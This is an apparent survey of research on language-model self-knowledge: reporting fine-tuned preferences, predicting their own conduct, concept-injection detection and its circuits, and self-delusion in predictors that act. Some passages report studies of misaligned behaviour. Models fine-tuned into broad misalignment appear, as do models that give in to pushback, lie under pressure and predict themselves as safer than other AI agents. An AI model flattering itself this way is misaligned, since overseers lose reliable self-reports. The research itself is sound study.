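The smallest change adds the product of two vectors to one weight matrix. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same results by leaving the weights alone and adding a single fixed vector to the model's activations. This suggests that fine-tuning on risky choices gives the network a constant push in a direction that stands for something like risk, and that the push affects both which lottery the model picks and which word it uses to describe itself. The vectors for risk-taking and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in place of the other mostly failed, so there was no sign that the model had a general ability to observe itself.

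Lindsey takes the lottery result as evidence of privileged access. Song, Mahowald and Hu propose instead that pretraining text may already link things like insecure code with people's statements about writing dangerous code. Either way, the result doesn't count as privileged access under Binder and colleagues' definition, because an observer with the fine-tuning data could say "risk-seeking" after looking at a few lottery choices. The models' reports still seem grounded, since the same change in the network causes both the behaviour and the description.

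When successive rounds of training change a model's behaviour, its descriptions of that behaviour can change to match. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, that makes models harmful well beyond the training topic. They then reversed the effect with further training. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired versions did. But *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which describes a way to train models to report on their own behaviour, calls this ability unreliable in models without such training.

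Random preferences make for a cleaner test, because pretraining text can't supply the answer. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version to make choices according to randomly generated weights, and the models could then report the weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, did the same with an open model, Qwen3-32B, so that they could look inside it. They trained it to choose for 100 fictitious characters. For example, Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine, might care a lot about noise and little about price. Each character has five weights $p_i$, and the correct choice is the item with the higher value of

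$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the item's score on attribute $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The training data contained only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

The model learned to make the choices long before it could describe them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated with the true weights at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with the implied ones at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose nearly as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. A 14-billion-parameter model became much better at describing its choices when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They think the preferences have to be stored early in the network, where the components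 that produce descriptions can use them. Models that described their choices accurately also used more of the same components for choosing and describing.

This experiment is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on choices can produce grounded reports. It isn't evidence of privileged access in the strict sense, because an observer with the training data could recover the preference weights by regression. The preferences belong to Gregor Samsa, so the experiment shows that a network can describe learned behaviour whether or not it acts under its own name.

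Naphade and colleagues tested the idea on a model's opening words. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary prompts so that the first or second word of each reply was one of 50 random labels. Then they asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" and allowed only the 50 labels as answers. The model gave the correct labels more often than before fine-tuning. Part of the improvement may be a learned response to the prompts, since a model trained to produce a certain label after a prompt may well produce it when the same prompt appears inside a question. Still, ordinary fine-tuning on outputs was enough to improve the model's answers to questions about itself, which it had not been trained to answer.

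### Predicting ordinary conduct

Developers would most like a model to predict how it will behave in situations they can't easily test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well nine models from six laboratories could predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. They ran the three most capable models both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often each model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to estimate these rates and correlated its estimates with the measured ones. They used the same procedure for lying under pressure, misuse of tools and other behaviour.

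| What the researchers asked or used | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |

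Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, estimated that it would give in zero per cent of the time, whatever the subject. When models were shown the exact questions, their answers matched their own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of another model's record than that model did itself, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. The models behaved quite differently from one another in several of the evaluations, so each had distinctive behaviour it could have known about. Larger models were not detectably better at knowing their own behaviour.

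The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers. When models working from a description estimated rates of harmful behaviour, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a picture of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about them, and add a favourable bias. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave.

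They also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models' predictions improved on the kind of question used in training, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before it.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why this is harder than predicting a second character. The network computes a single short answer in one pass, so training can connect a report to that answer. No single pass computes how often a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, and that rate results from all the model's weights together. The risk-seeking models seem to be an exception, perhaps because fine-tuning stored their tendency as a constant push toward risk in every pass.

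### Base models and tuned models

Apart from the calibration results and part of the grammar study, the evidence so far comes from models that had already been post-trained. Jędrzej Maczan compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions across the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families to find out where self-referential text comes from. Such text includes discussion of a model's own processes or uncertainty about its nature. In 6,400 generated texts, the tuned models produced 2.4 times as much of it as the base models, but the base models produced more than 90 times as much as the control baselines. Maczan concludes that self-referential text emerges in pretraining and that tuning amplifies and reshapes it. The count does not measure whether the statements were true.

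Base and tuned models differ more sharply when they read their own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters makes more confident next-token predictions on text it generated itself than on text from other models. The researchers checked that Llama's writing isn't simply easier to predict, and found that each model they tested was most confident on its own text. The base model showed no such gap. Similarly, in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that the tuned model could reliably tell its own writing from that of humans, but the base model could not. They attribute the ability to the tuned model's experience with its own outputs during post-training. One would expect the base models to fail, since pretraining never trains a model on its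 own output. However, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and found that they rarely recognised their own text more often than chance.

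## Whether models can report their own internal states, and when this appears in training

The experiments described so far compared a model's statements about itself with its behaviour, which an outside observer can also measure. Researchers can also test self-knowledge by changing something inside the network without changing the text, then asking the model about the change. The conversation up to that point contains no evidence of the change, so a model that reliably answers correctly must be using its internal state. Researchers have run such tests on models from every stage of training, and the results depend heavily on how they ask the question.

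### Concept injection

For every token it reads, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. In concept injection, a researcher adds something to it as well. Lindsey began by making a vector for each of 50 words. For "bread", he asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted its average activations for other words:

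$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}.$$

In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials. On those trials he added the vector to the activations $h$ at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. Control trials had no injection. On every trial, the model had to report whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

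Naming an injected concept is easier than detecting the injection. Adding a bread vector late in the network makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is, so a model that has already written "the thought is about" tends to finish the sentence correctly. The vector doesn't make the word "yes" more likely in this way, so to report the injection, the network has to detect that something in its activations doesn't fit the conversation and use that to answer. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model said it had detected an injection before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

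We learn little from a model's "yes" without control trials. Suppose a model claims detection on 40 per cent of injection trials. If it never claims detection on control trials, each "yes" is evidence of an injection. If it also says "yes" on 40 per cent of control trials, its answers carry no information about the injection, although some will be right by luck. Researchers therefore subtract the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate, and a result of zero means the model can't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

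Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1 from 2025. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 per cent of trials when he injected the vectors at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released models gave no false positives in 100 control trials. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions with the answer "no" did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often, so the vectors were not just making it agreeable. To check whether the model might be claiming detection only as a way to mention the concept, Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected 18 per cent of injections.

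The model failed most trials, sometimes in unusual ways. After an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high injection strengths, the concept dominated the model's replies, and they stopped making sense.

In a related experiment, Lindsey wrote the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model tended to say it had meant the word. Its answer therefore depended on its activations before the word, which the transcript doesn't show.

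The base models that Lindsey tested had fairly high false-positive rates, and none scored above zero after he subtracted those rates. He concluded that post-training is key to eliciting the ability to report internal states, but his experiment could not show which part of post-training was responsible.

### Detection across training stages

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) studied that question in open models. The base version of Google's Gemma3-27B reported an injection on 42.3 per cent of control trials, and on 39.5 to 41.7 per cent of injection trials at all but the highest strength. The post-trained version detected about 39 per cent of injections and gave no false positives. The two versions would look equally capable if only the "yes" answers on injection trials were counted.

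The Allen Institute has released checkpoints of its OLMo-3.1-32B model from each stage of training. Neither the base model nor the supervised fine-tuned version could distinguish injection trials from control trials. The model first did so after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. Its false-positive rate fell to about zero, while it still detected a moderate share of the injections.

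To find out what in preference training was responsible, Macar and colleagues took the version with supervised fine-tuning and trained it further in several ways, using 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

| Further training | True positives minus false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
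| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

A negative number means the model said "yes" less often when there was an injection. The first and fifth rows used the same preferred answers, so training on good answers was not enough, and the effect required the contrast with worse answers. The subject of the answers mattered much less. Pairs from any single subject area gave a positive result, between +3.8 and +14.9, and the effect remained when the team left out any one area.

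This counts against the missing-reward argument, because the ability appeared even though ordinary preference pairs do not reward a model for detecting injections any more than web pages do.

Training with the next-token loss can also teach a model to detect words injected into its activations, given the right examples. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, which they then added to Gemma's activations at all times. The training examples were sentences in which the model correctly reported an injected word or correctly denied an injection. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points without adding false positives. This is supervised fine-tuning, except that it changes very little of the network. Fine-tuning on preferred answers had failed, presumably because this method's examples, unlike those, had right answers that depended on the model's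 own activations. Binder and colleagues' models likewise needed examples of their own behaviour before they could predict it.

### How Gemma detects an injection

Macar and colleagues then traced how the post-trained Gemma produces a "yes". They broke each layer's computation into features, components that respond to particular patterns, and found a two-stage circuit.

The later stage consists of gate features, which push the answer towards "no". They are most active without an injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. The earlier stage, in the layers just after the injection, consists of hundreds of thousands of features that the team calls evidence carriers. Each responds weakly to certain disturbances. Some are tied to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others normally respond to interjections and abrupt changes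 of topic. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, which removes the support for "no" and allows the model to answer "yes".

The team checked this by changing the features directly. Resetting the gates to their control-trial values cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' injection-trial values into control trials made the model claim detection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. When the team switched off the evidence carriers for six example concepts, the activity of the most important gate roughly doubled.

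Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming the concept. When the researchers started the reply with a claim of detection and left the model to name it, accuracy fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Naming seems to rely mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers.

Macar and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. If the explanation were right, only one direction in each pair should trigger detection. In 23.3 per cent of the pairs, both did.

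The gate's response to injections was much weaker in the base model. Preference training may have given Gemma a firm default answer of "no", which a disturbance can overturn. The base model had no firm default, and its answers did not depend on whether there was an injection.

### Locating a disturbance

Yes-or-no questions may be unreliable even with good controls, because a disturbance can shift the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for reasons unrelated to detection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that such shifts fully explained the apparent successes in their own yes-or-no tests. They also disturbed the activations for one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence it was, a question that a general tendency to say "yes" can't help answer. The model did far better than chance, but only when the disturbance was in the early layers.

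In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used disturbances that don't represent any concept. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest, while Gaussian noise adds a random number to each. The team showed eight post-trained models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them, and asked the models which one it was. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80 per cent of the time, and most reached a perfect score.

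The models did not pick the disturbed sentence for every question. When asked which sentence was about animals, for example, they stayed above 95 per cent accuracy over a range of strengths at which they could already locate the disturbance. For most models, the disturbed sentence was also no less probable than its undisturbed version, so these models were not simply choosing the more surprising text.

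Fornasiere and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo-3.1-32B at different points in its training. For most of the first stage of pretraining, its answers were at chance. They improved in the last few checkpoints, long after the model had learned to answer simple questions about the sentences. The finished base model located the disturbance almost perfectly, but by then it had also gone through two shorter stages, whose training data included instruction examples and written-out reasoning.

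Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, made the task harder by using nine sentences, so that chance is 11.1 per cent. They added a vector, four times the typical size of the activations, to the activations of every word in one sentence. When they added it at the first layer (layer 0), the OLMo 3 32B base model named the right sentence 89.6 per cent of the time. At layer 6, accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

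The higher figure is a best case, because the team chose that layer and strength after seeing where the base model scored highest. But even the lower figure is more than three times chance, and both come from a model with no post-training.

It isn't clear why the layer matters so much. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a late disturbance leaves too few layers for attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, to carry the signal to the answer. But that can hardly explain a drop between layers 0 and 6 of a 64-layer network, because nearly all the layers come after both.

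### Why detection and localisation come apart

Pretraining thus seems to produce the ability to locate a disturbance, while the ability to say whether one occurred comes later. Part of the difference might come from the type of disturbance, since Macar and colleagues injected concepts and Fornasiere and colleagues added noise. But Fornasiere and colleagues also tested both abilities with the same kind of noise, and the OLMo base model that located it almost perfectly answered at chance when shown one sentence and asked whether a disturbance had occurred.

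Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to think about this. Suppose that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence for a disturbance. The evidence varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and a disturbance raises its average from 0 to $d$. The model says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a criterion $c$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, we get

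$$\text{false positives} = \Phi(-c), \qquad \text{true positives} = \Phi(d - c).$$

If the model instead has to choose between two sentences, it can pick the one with more evidence. It is then right with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, which doesn't depend on the criterion.

When $d = 1$, a model with a criterion of 0.5 detects 69 per cent of disturbances and has a false-positive rate of 31 per cent. Raising the criterion to 2 lowers these figures to 16 per cent and 2 per cent. With either criterion, the model correctly picks which of two sentences was disturbed 76 per cent of the time. A model that almost always answers "no" can therefore still be good at locating disturbances.

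This fits what happened to OLMo late in its training. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered "yes" more often as the noise got stronger. Preference training then made "yes" rarer at every strength, and also on questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin the researcher had flipped landed on heads. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that preference training raised the criterion without reducing sensitivity. They found no sign that the model had learned to deny perturbations in particular.

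The criterion can't explain the base models' results, however. If $d$ is above zero, true positives exceed false positives whatever the criterion is, and in the Gemma base model they did not. One possible explanation is that the evidence also varies between conversations, for instance with the wording of the prompt. This variation cancels out when a model compares two sentences in the same conversation, but not when it judges a single sentence. If the shared variation were ten times as large as the variation between sentences, a model with 42 per cent false positives would have only 46 per cent true positives, but it would still choose correctly between two sentences 76 per cent of the time.

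Another possibility is that the evidence has no effect on whether a base model says "yes". Pretraining text is full of questions about which item in a list has some property, so a network gets plenty of practice at finding the item that stands out and giving its label. Very little text would teach it to say "yes" when its own activations are unusual. The weak gate response in the Gemma base model fits this explanation better.

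Results for supervised fine-tuning also conflict. The fine-tuned OLMo could detect noise in Fornasiere and colleagues' test, but in Macar and colleagues' test it said "yes" less often with an injection than without one. Noise throughout the network may be easier to detect than a vector added at one layer. So the finding that detection requires preference training holds for concept injection, but not for every disturbance. In the concept-injection test, preference training must have done more than make OLMo cautious, because under this model of detection, a change in criterion can't turn a negative difference in "yes" rates into a positive one.

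### Simpler explanations

Even the successes may require much less than "introspection" implies. Rubin and colleagues tested how easily a disturbance in the activations can be located. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier separate from the model, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a tiny fraction of the total, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were exactly at chance. Before the model had any training, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. In a separate test on networks with random weights, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5 per cent of the time from activations just after the list, and 21.5 per cent from activations 256 tokens later.

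A disturbance evidently spreads to later tokens whether or not the network has learned anything, so its trace is not evidence of a self-model. The early checkpoint also shows that a trace isn't enough to produce a correct answer. The network had to learn to use the trace, and it did so with next-token prediction as its only loss. This ability may be modest. Rubin and colleagues caution that a model could report such an easily accessible signal without being able to report on its reasoning or other parts of its computation.

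It is also unclear how much models can tell about what they detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it.

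When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones could take more than 40. The model seems to detect that something is unusual and then guess, with the continuing injection gradually pushing it towards the right word. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding that Gemma has separate machinery for naming the concept.

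Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that the detection results can be fragile. They asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into a different model, about which it had no evidence. With injections at many layers, it answered "yes" about as often as it did about itself. At the layers where the rates differed, they asked it stranger questions. On 29 per cent of trials at one setting, it answered that it felt it had hands, and on 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought in itself more often than it gave either of these answers. In an earlier version of the paper, they had taken the gap between its answers about itself and about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this when a longer prompt about Qwen itself lowered its detection rate just as much.

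Some evidence suggests that models detect more than the presence of a disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues asked their eight models whether a sentence had undergone dropout or noise. Two Qwen models identified both more accurately as the disturbance grew stronger, including when the labels were the synonyms "masking" and "jitter". The other six models did not show this pattern. The two Qwen models did not show it with any of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", so the disturbances weren't just favouring one of the two answers. According to the technical reports on these models, their developers used neither dropout nor noise in training. Fornasiere and colleagues do not know how the models connect the words with the effects.

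Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise two further objections. One is that a model may be able to work out the answer from its input. They re-examined an experiment in which Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups by a model's own activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. A probe that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This objection doesn't apply to the localisation tests, where the text stays the same and only the activations change.

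The other objection does apply to concept injection. A model that reports an injected thought may only be detecting that something is unusual. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and filled the prompt with instructions to be obsessed with some concept. When Gemma3-27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection on 48.5 per cent of these trials, compared with 10.9 per cent of the trials that had one.

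That comparison is a little unfair because neither answer described a manipulated prompt, so the researchers added prompt manipulation as a third option. All the models that had passed the two-option test failed this one. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40.2 per cent of real injections as injections and 37.6 per cent as prompt manipulation.

Singh and colleagues infer that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They also argue that even a model that passed their test might not represent its own states as such. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some activation is too large would be accurate, but nobody would say it introspects. Gemma's circuit is more complicated than such a program because it combines many weak signals. Still, it appears to work as an anomaly detector, and some of its components normally respond to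 surprises in text. This would explain how preference training could produce the ability without any examples of injections, since the network may have adapted components it already used to process text.

These reports are still grounded, and they give the model privileged access compared with someone who reads only the conversation. But they contain very little information. They indicate that something is wrong, perhaps where, and, less reliably, what it is.

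### Signals that do not reach the answer

Models may also have more information than their answers show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking the model whether it had detected anything, so the only remaining traces were in the stored results of the earlier computation, which the model uses when processing new tokens.

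With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one, so the model appeared unable to detect injections. The team then used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an intermediate layer to show what the answer would be if the computation stopped there. With an injection, "yes" became much more probable from about layer 48, peaked around layer 60, and dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers.

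Changing the prompt brought out some of this signal. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a transformer could have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 per cent, with 0.8 per cent false positives. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this question. A vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, worked well even without the document, but it may be easier, since a model could answer it from the concept's lingering effect without detecting the interference.

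The team also tested whether the model's choice from a list would reveal which concept they had injected. They gave it nine concepts, shuffled and numbered, and read its choice from a late intermediate layer. With the best of 24 prompts, the choice was correct 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". It carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 = 3.17$. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

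Post-training may be one cause of the suppression, since developers often train assistants not to claim inner states. Macar and colleagues found support for this when they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals. At a fairly low injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. In OLMo, by contrast, preference training made the model answer "no" more often even to questions about coin flips, which looks like general caution. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that pretraining could contribute too, since text in which an AI correctly reports on its own activations is rare.

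Prompts that help one model can hurt another. The explanatory document that helped the Qwen model lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. A model's denial in response to a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about its internal state.

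## Why a predictor that acts can mistake its own actions for evidence

To learn from experience, a model has to distinguish what it did from what it observed. A doctor's prescription is evidence about a patient because the doctor has examined the patient, but the same prescription written by a language model with no information about the patient is not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model trained to predict an expert can treat its own actions as evidence about hidden facts, even if it predicts the expert perfectly. The paper calls this error self-delusion.

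### The prize and the frog

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of many such games. The records include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

Half the records begin with box 1 and half with box 2, and all of them end with a prize. To minimize its loss, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2 and, once a box is open, gives the prize a probability of 1. These predictions about the expert are correct.

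Now the model plays the game itself. Its context doesn't show where the prize is, so sampling a box from its own predictions amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it opens box 1. Its context now looks just like a record in which the expert opened box 1, so it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, when the correct probability is 1/2.

Bayes' rule shows where the mistake comes from. Write $\theta$ for the box with the prize, $a$ for the box opened and $o$ for what is inside. Someone watching the expert should use

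$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

When the model has picked the box itself, the correct formula is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The only difference is the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would open this box if the prize were in box $\theta$. Before anyone looks inside, the last factor drops out of both formulas. With the expert's factor, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is

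$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1,$$

and without it, the probability stays at 1/2.

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention, meaning that something other than its usual causes set the value of $a$. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger is not. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is, because the prize's location caused it. The model's own choice is an intervention, like pushing the needle, so it is not evidence of the location. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Here the effect is seeing what the box contains, which is evidence whether the expert or the model chose the box.

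The deluded model can't even learn from those effects. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, the first formula gives zero for both boxes, because the expert never finds a frog. The second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2.

### How the error can sustain itself

In a noisier game, the model can keep making the same bad choice. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. One pays out 75 per cent of the time, and each of the others pays out 25 per cent of the time. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

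Suppose an imitator of this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide by three the odds that machine 3, rather than any one other machine, is the best. But if the imitator treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

In two of three simulated 20-round games, an imitator that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine. In one game it played the same bad machine 19 times, although it won only five times in all. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each game. Three games can only illustrate the problem, but the arithmetic behind it doesn't depend on their results.

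### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion requires that the demonstrator's actions were influenced by a fact hidden from the model. If the records include the prize's location, and the model is also given the location when it plays, its choice is no further evidence of where the prize is, and the two formulas agree. The error also matters little if later observations quickly reveal the hidden fact.

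People write about things they have seen, looked up or felt, so their text often depends on facts it doesn't state. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author have usually checked, so a name in the training text is good evidence of authorship. Once the model's own guess is in its context, the model may treat it as the same kind of evidence and continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

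Collecting more records of experts doesn't help, because every new record also ends with a prize. A larger model fitted to the same records makes the same prediction. Ortega and colleagues also stress that the right correction depends on what causes what. For example, if someone placed the prize in whichever box the player chose, the choice would reveal where the prize is.

### Training on the model's own actions

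As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose having the expert watch while the model plays. The model predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action, which goes into the history. The expert says what they would have done, and the loss compares the model's prediction with that answer. Ortega and colleagues call this a counterfactual signal, because the expert's action never takes place. For observations, the loss compares the prediction with what actually happened, which they call a factual signal.

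A flexible enough model trained to the minimum of this loss provably treats its own past actions as interventions. In the game with the boxes, this happens because the model chooses without knowing where the prize is, so it finds a frog in half the games in which it opens box 1. Training with the ordinary next-token loss on what is in the box then leads it to predict the prize with probability 1/2, whereas the same loss led it to predict the prize with probability 1 when the records came from the expert.

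On-policy data can teach the distinction without anyone explaining causation to the model. Predicting the box's contents doesn't require the expert. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Ten switches had fixed correct settings, and the other five had random ones in each game. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the whole code, and it expected the lock to open after its own guesses too. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own attempts, labelled as failures when the lock stayed shut. The KL divergence between its predictions and the true chance of opening fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success at opening the lock hardly improved, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because it still didn't know the code.

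For a model to learn from its actions through the loop between acting and perceiving that Kulveit and colleagues describe, its training data must include the outcomes of those actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's writing goes back into its training data as ordinary text, training on it confirms the model's delusions. The next version can learn to be careful from a record that contains both the guess "Maxwell" and a reader's correction, but from the guess alone it learns that Maxwell was the author.

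Training on a mix of the expert's games and the model's own creates another problem if nothing shows which is which. If half the games come from each, the best prediction after an open box is a prize with probability 0.75, which is wrong for both players. Ortega and colleagues suggest using different symbols for an action the model observes and the same action when the model takes it. They compare this to the copy of each motor command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

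Labeling the assistant's turns in a chat doesn't fully solve this, because developers also fine-tune models on assistant replies that other models wrote. The model would need some other sign of who wrote a reply. Some post-trained models are more confident when predicting their own text, which may be such a sign.

A predictor can also be wrong about what it will do next. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates those winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. After a diamond, it would always pick two more and win, but it makes its first pick as if an average player would make the other two.

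Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The probability that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to an optimal policy in any finite game with a win-or-lose reward, provided the starting policy gives every action nonzero probability and the player can see the full state. This is a fairly direct case of on-policy data improving both a model's play and its implicit picture of itself.

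### Predicting actions and observations together

Language models predict a single sequence in which their own outputs are the same kind of token as everyone else's. Two theoretical works from 2025 study an ideal learner that predicts this way. Both build on AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that would need unlimited computation. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights based on what it observes, and plans to maximize its reward. It treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it predicts, so it can't mistake them for evidence.

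Wyeth and Hutter (2025) remove that separation in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their "joint AIXI" predicts actions and observations as one sequence, and it gives more weight to hypotheses that would have predicted its own actions. They study it in a very simple environment, where each observation copies the action before it. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the observations so far shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are.

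This proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, using a sequence that no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. The result also depends on the fact that the predictor's probabilities can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the probabilities to add up to one, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, even with adversarial actions, as long as the interaction never ends. Its observations eventually outweigh whatever it wrongly infers from its actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this extends to environments with chance, such as the slot machines.

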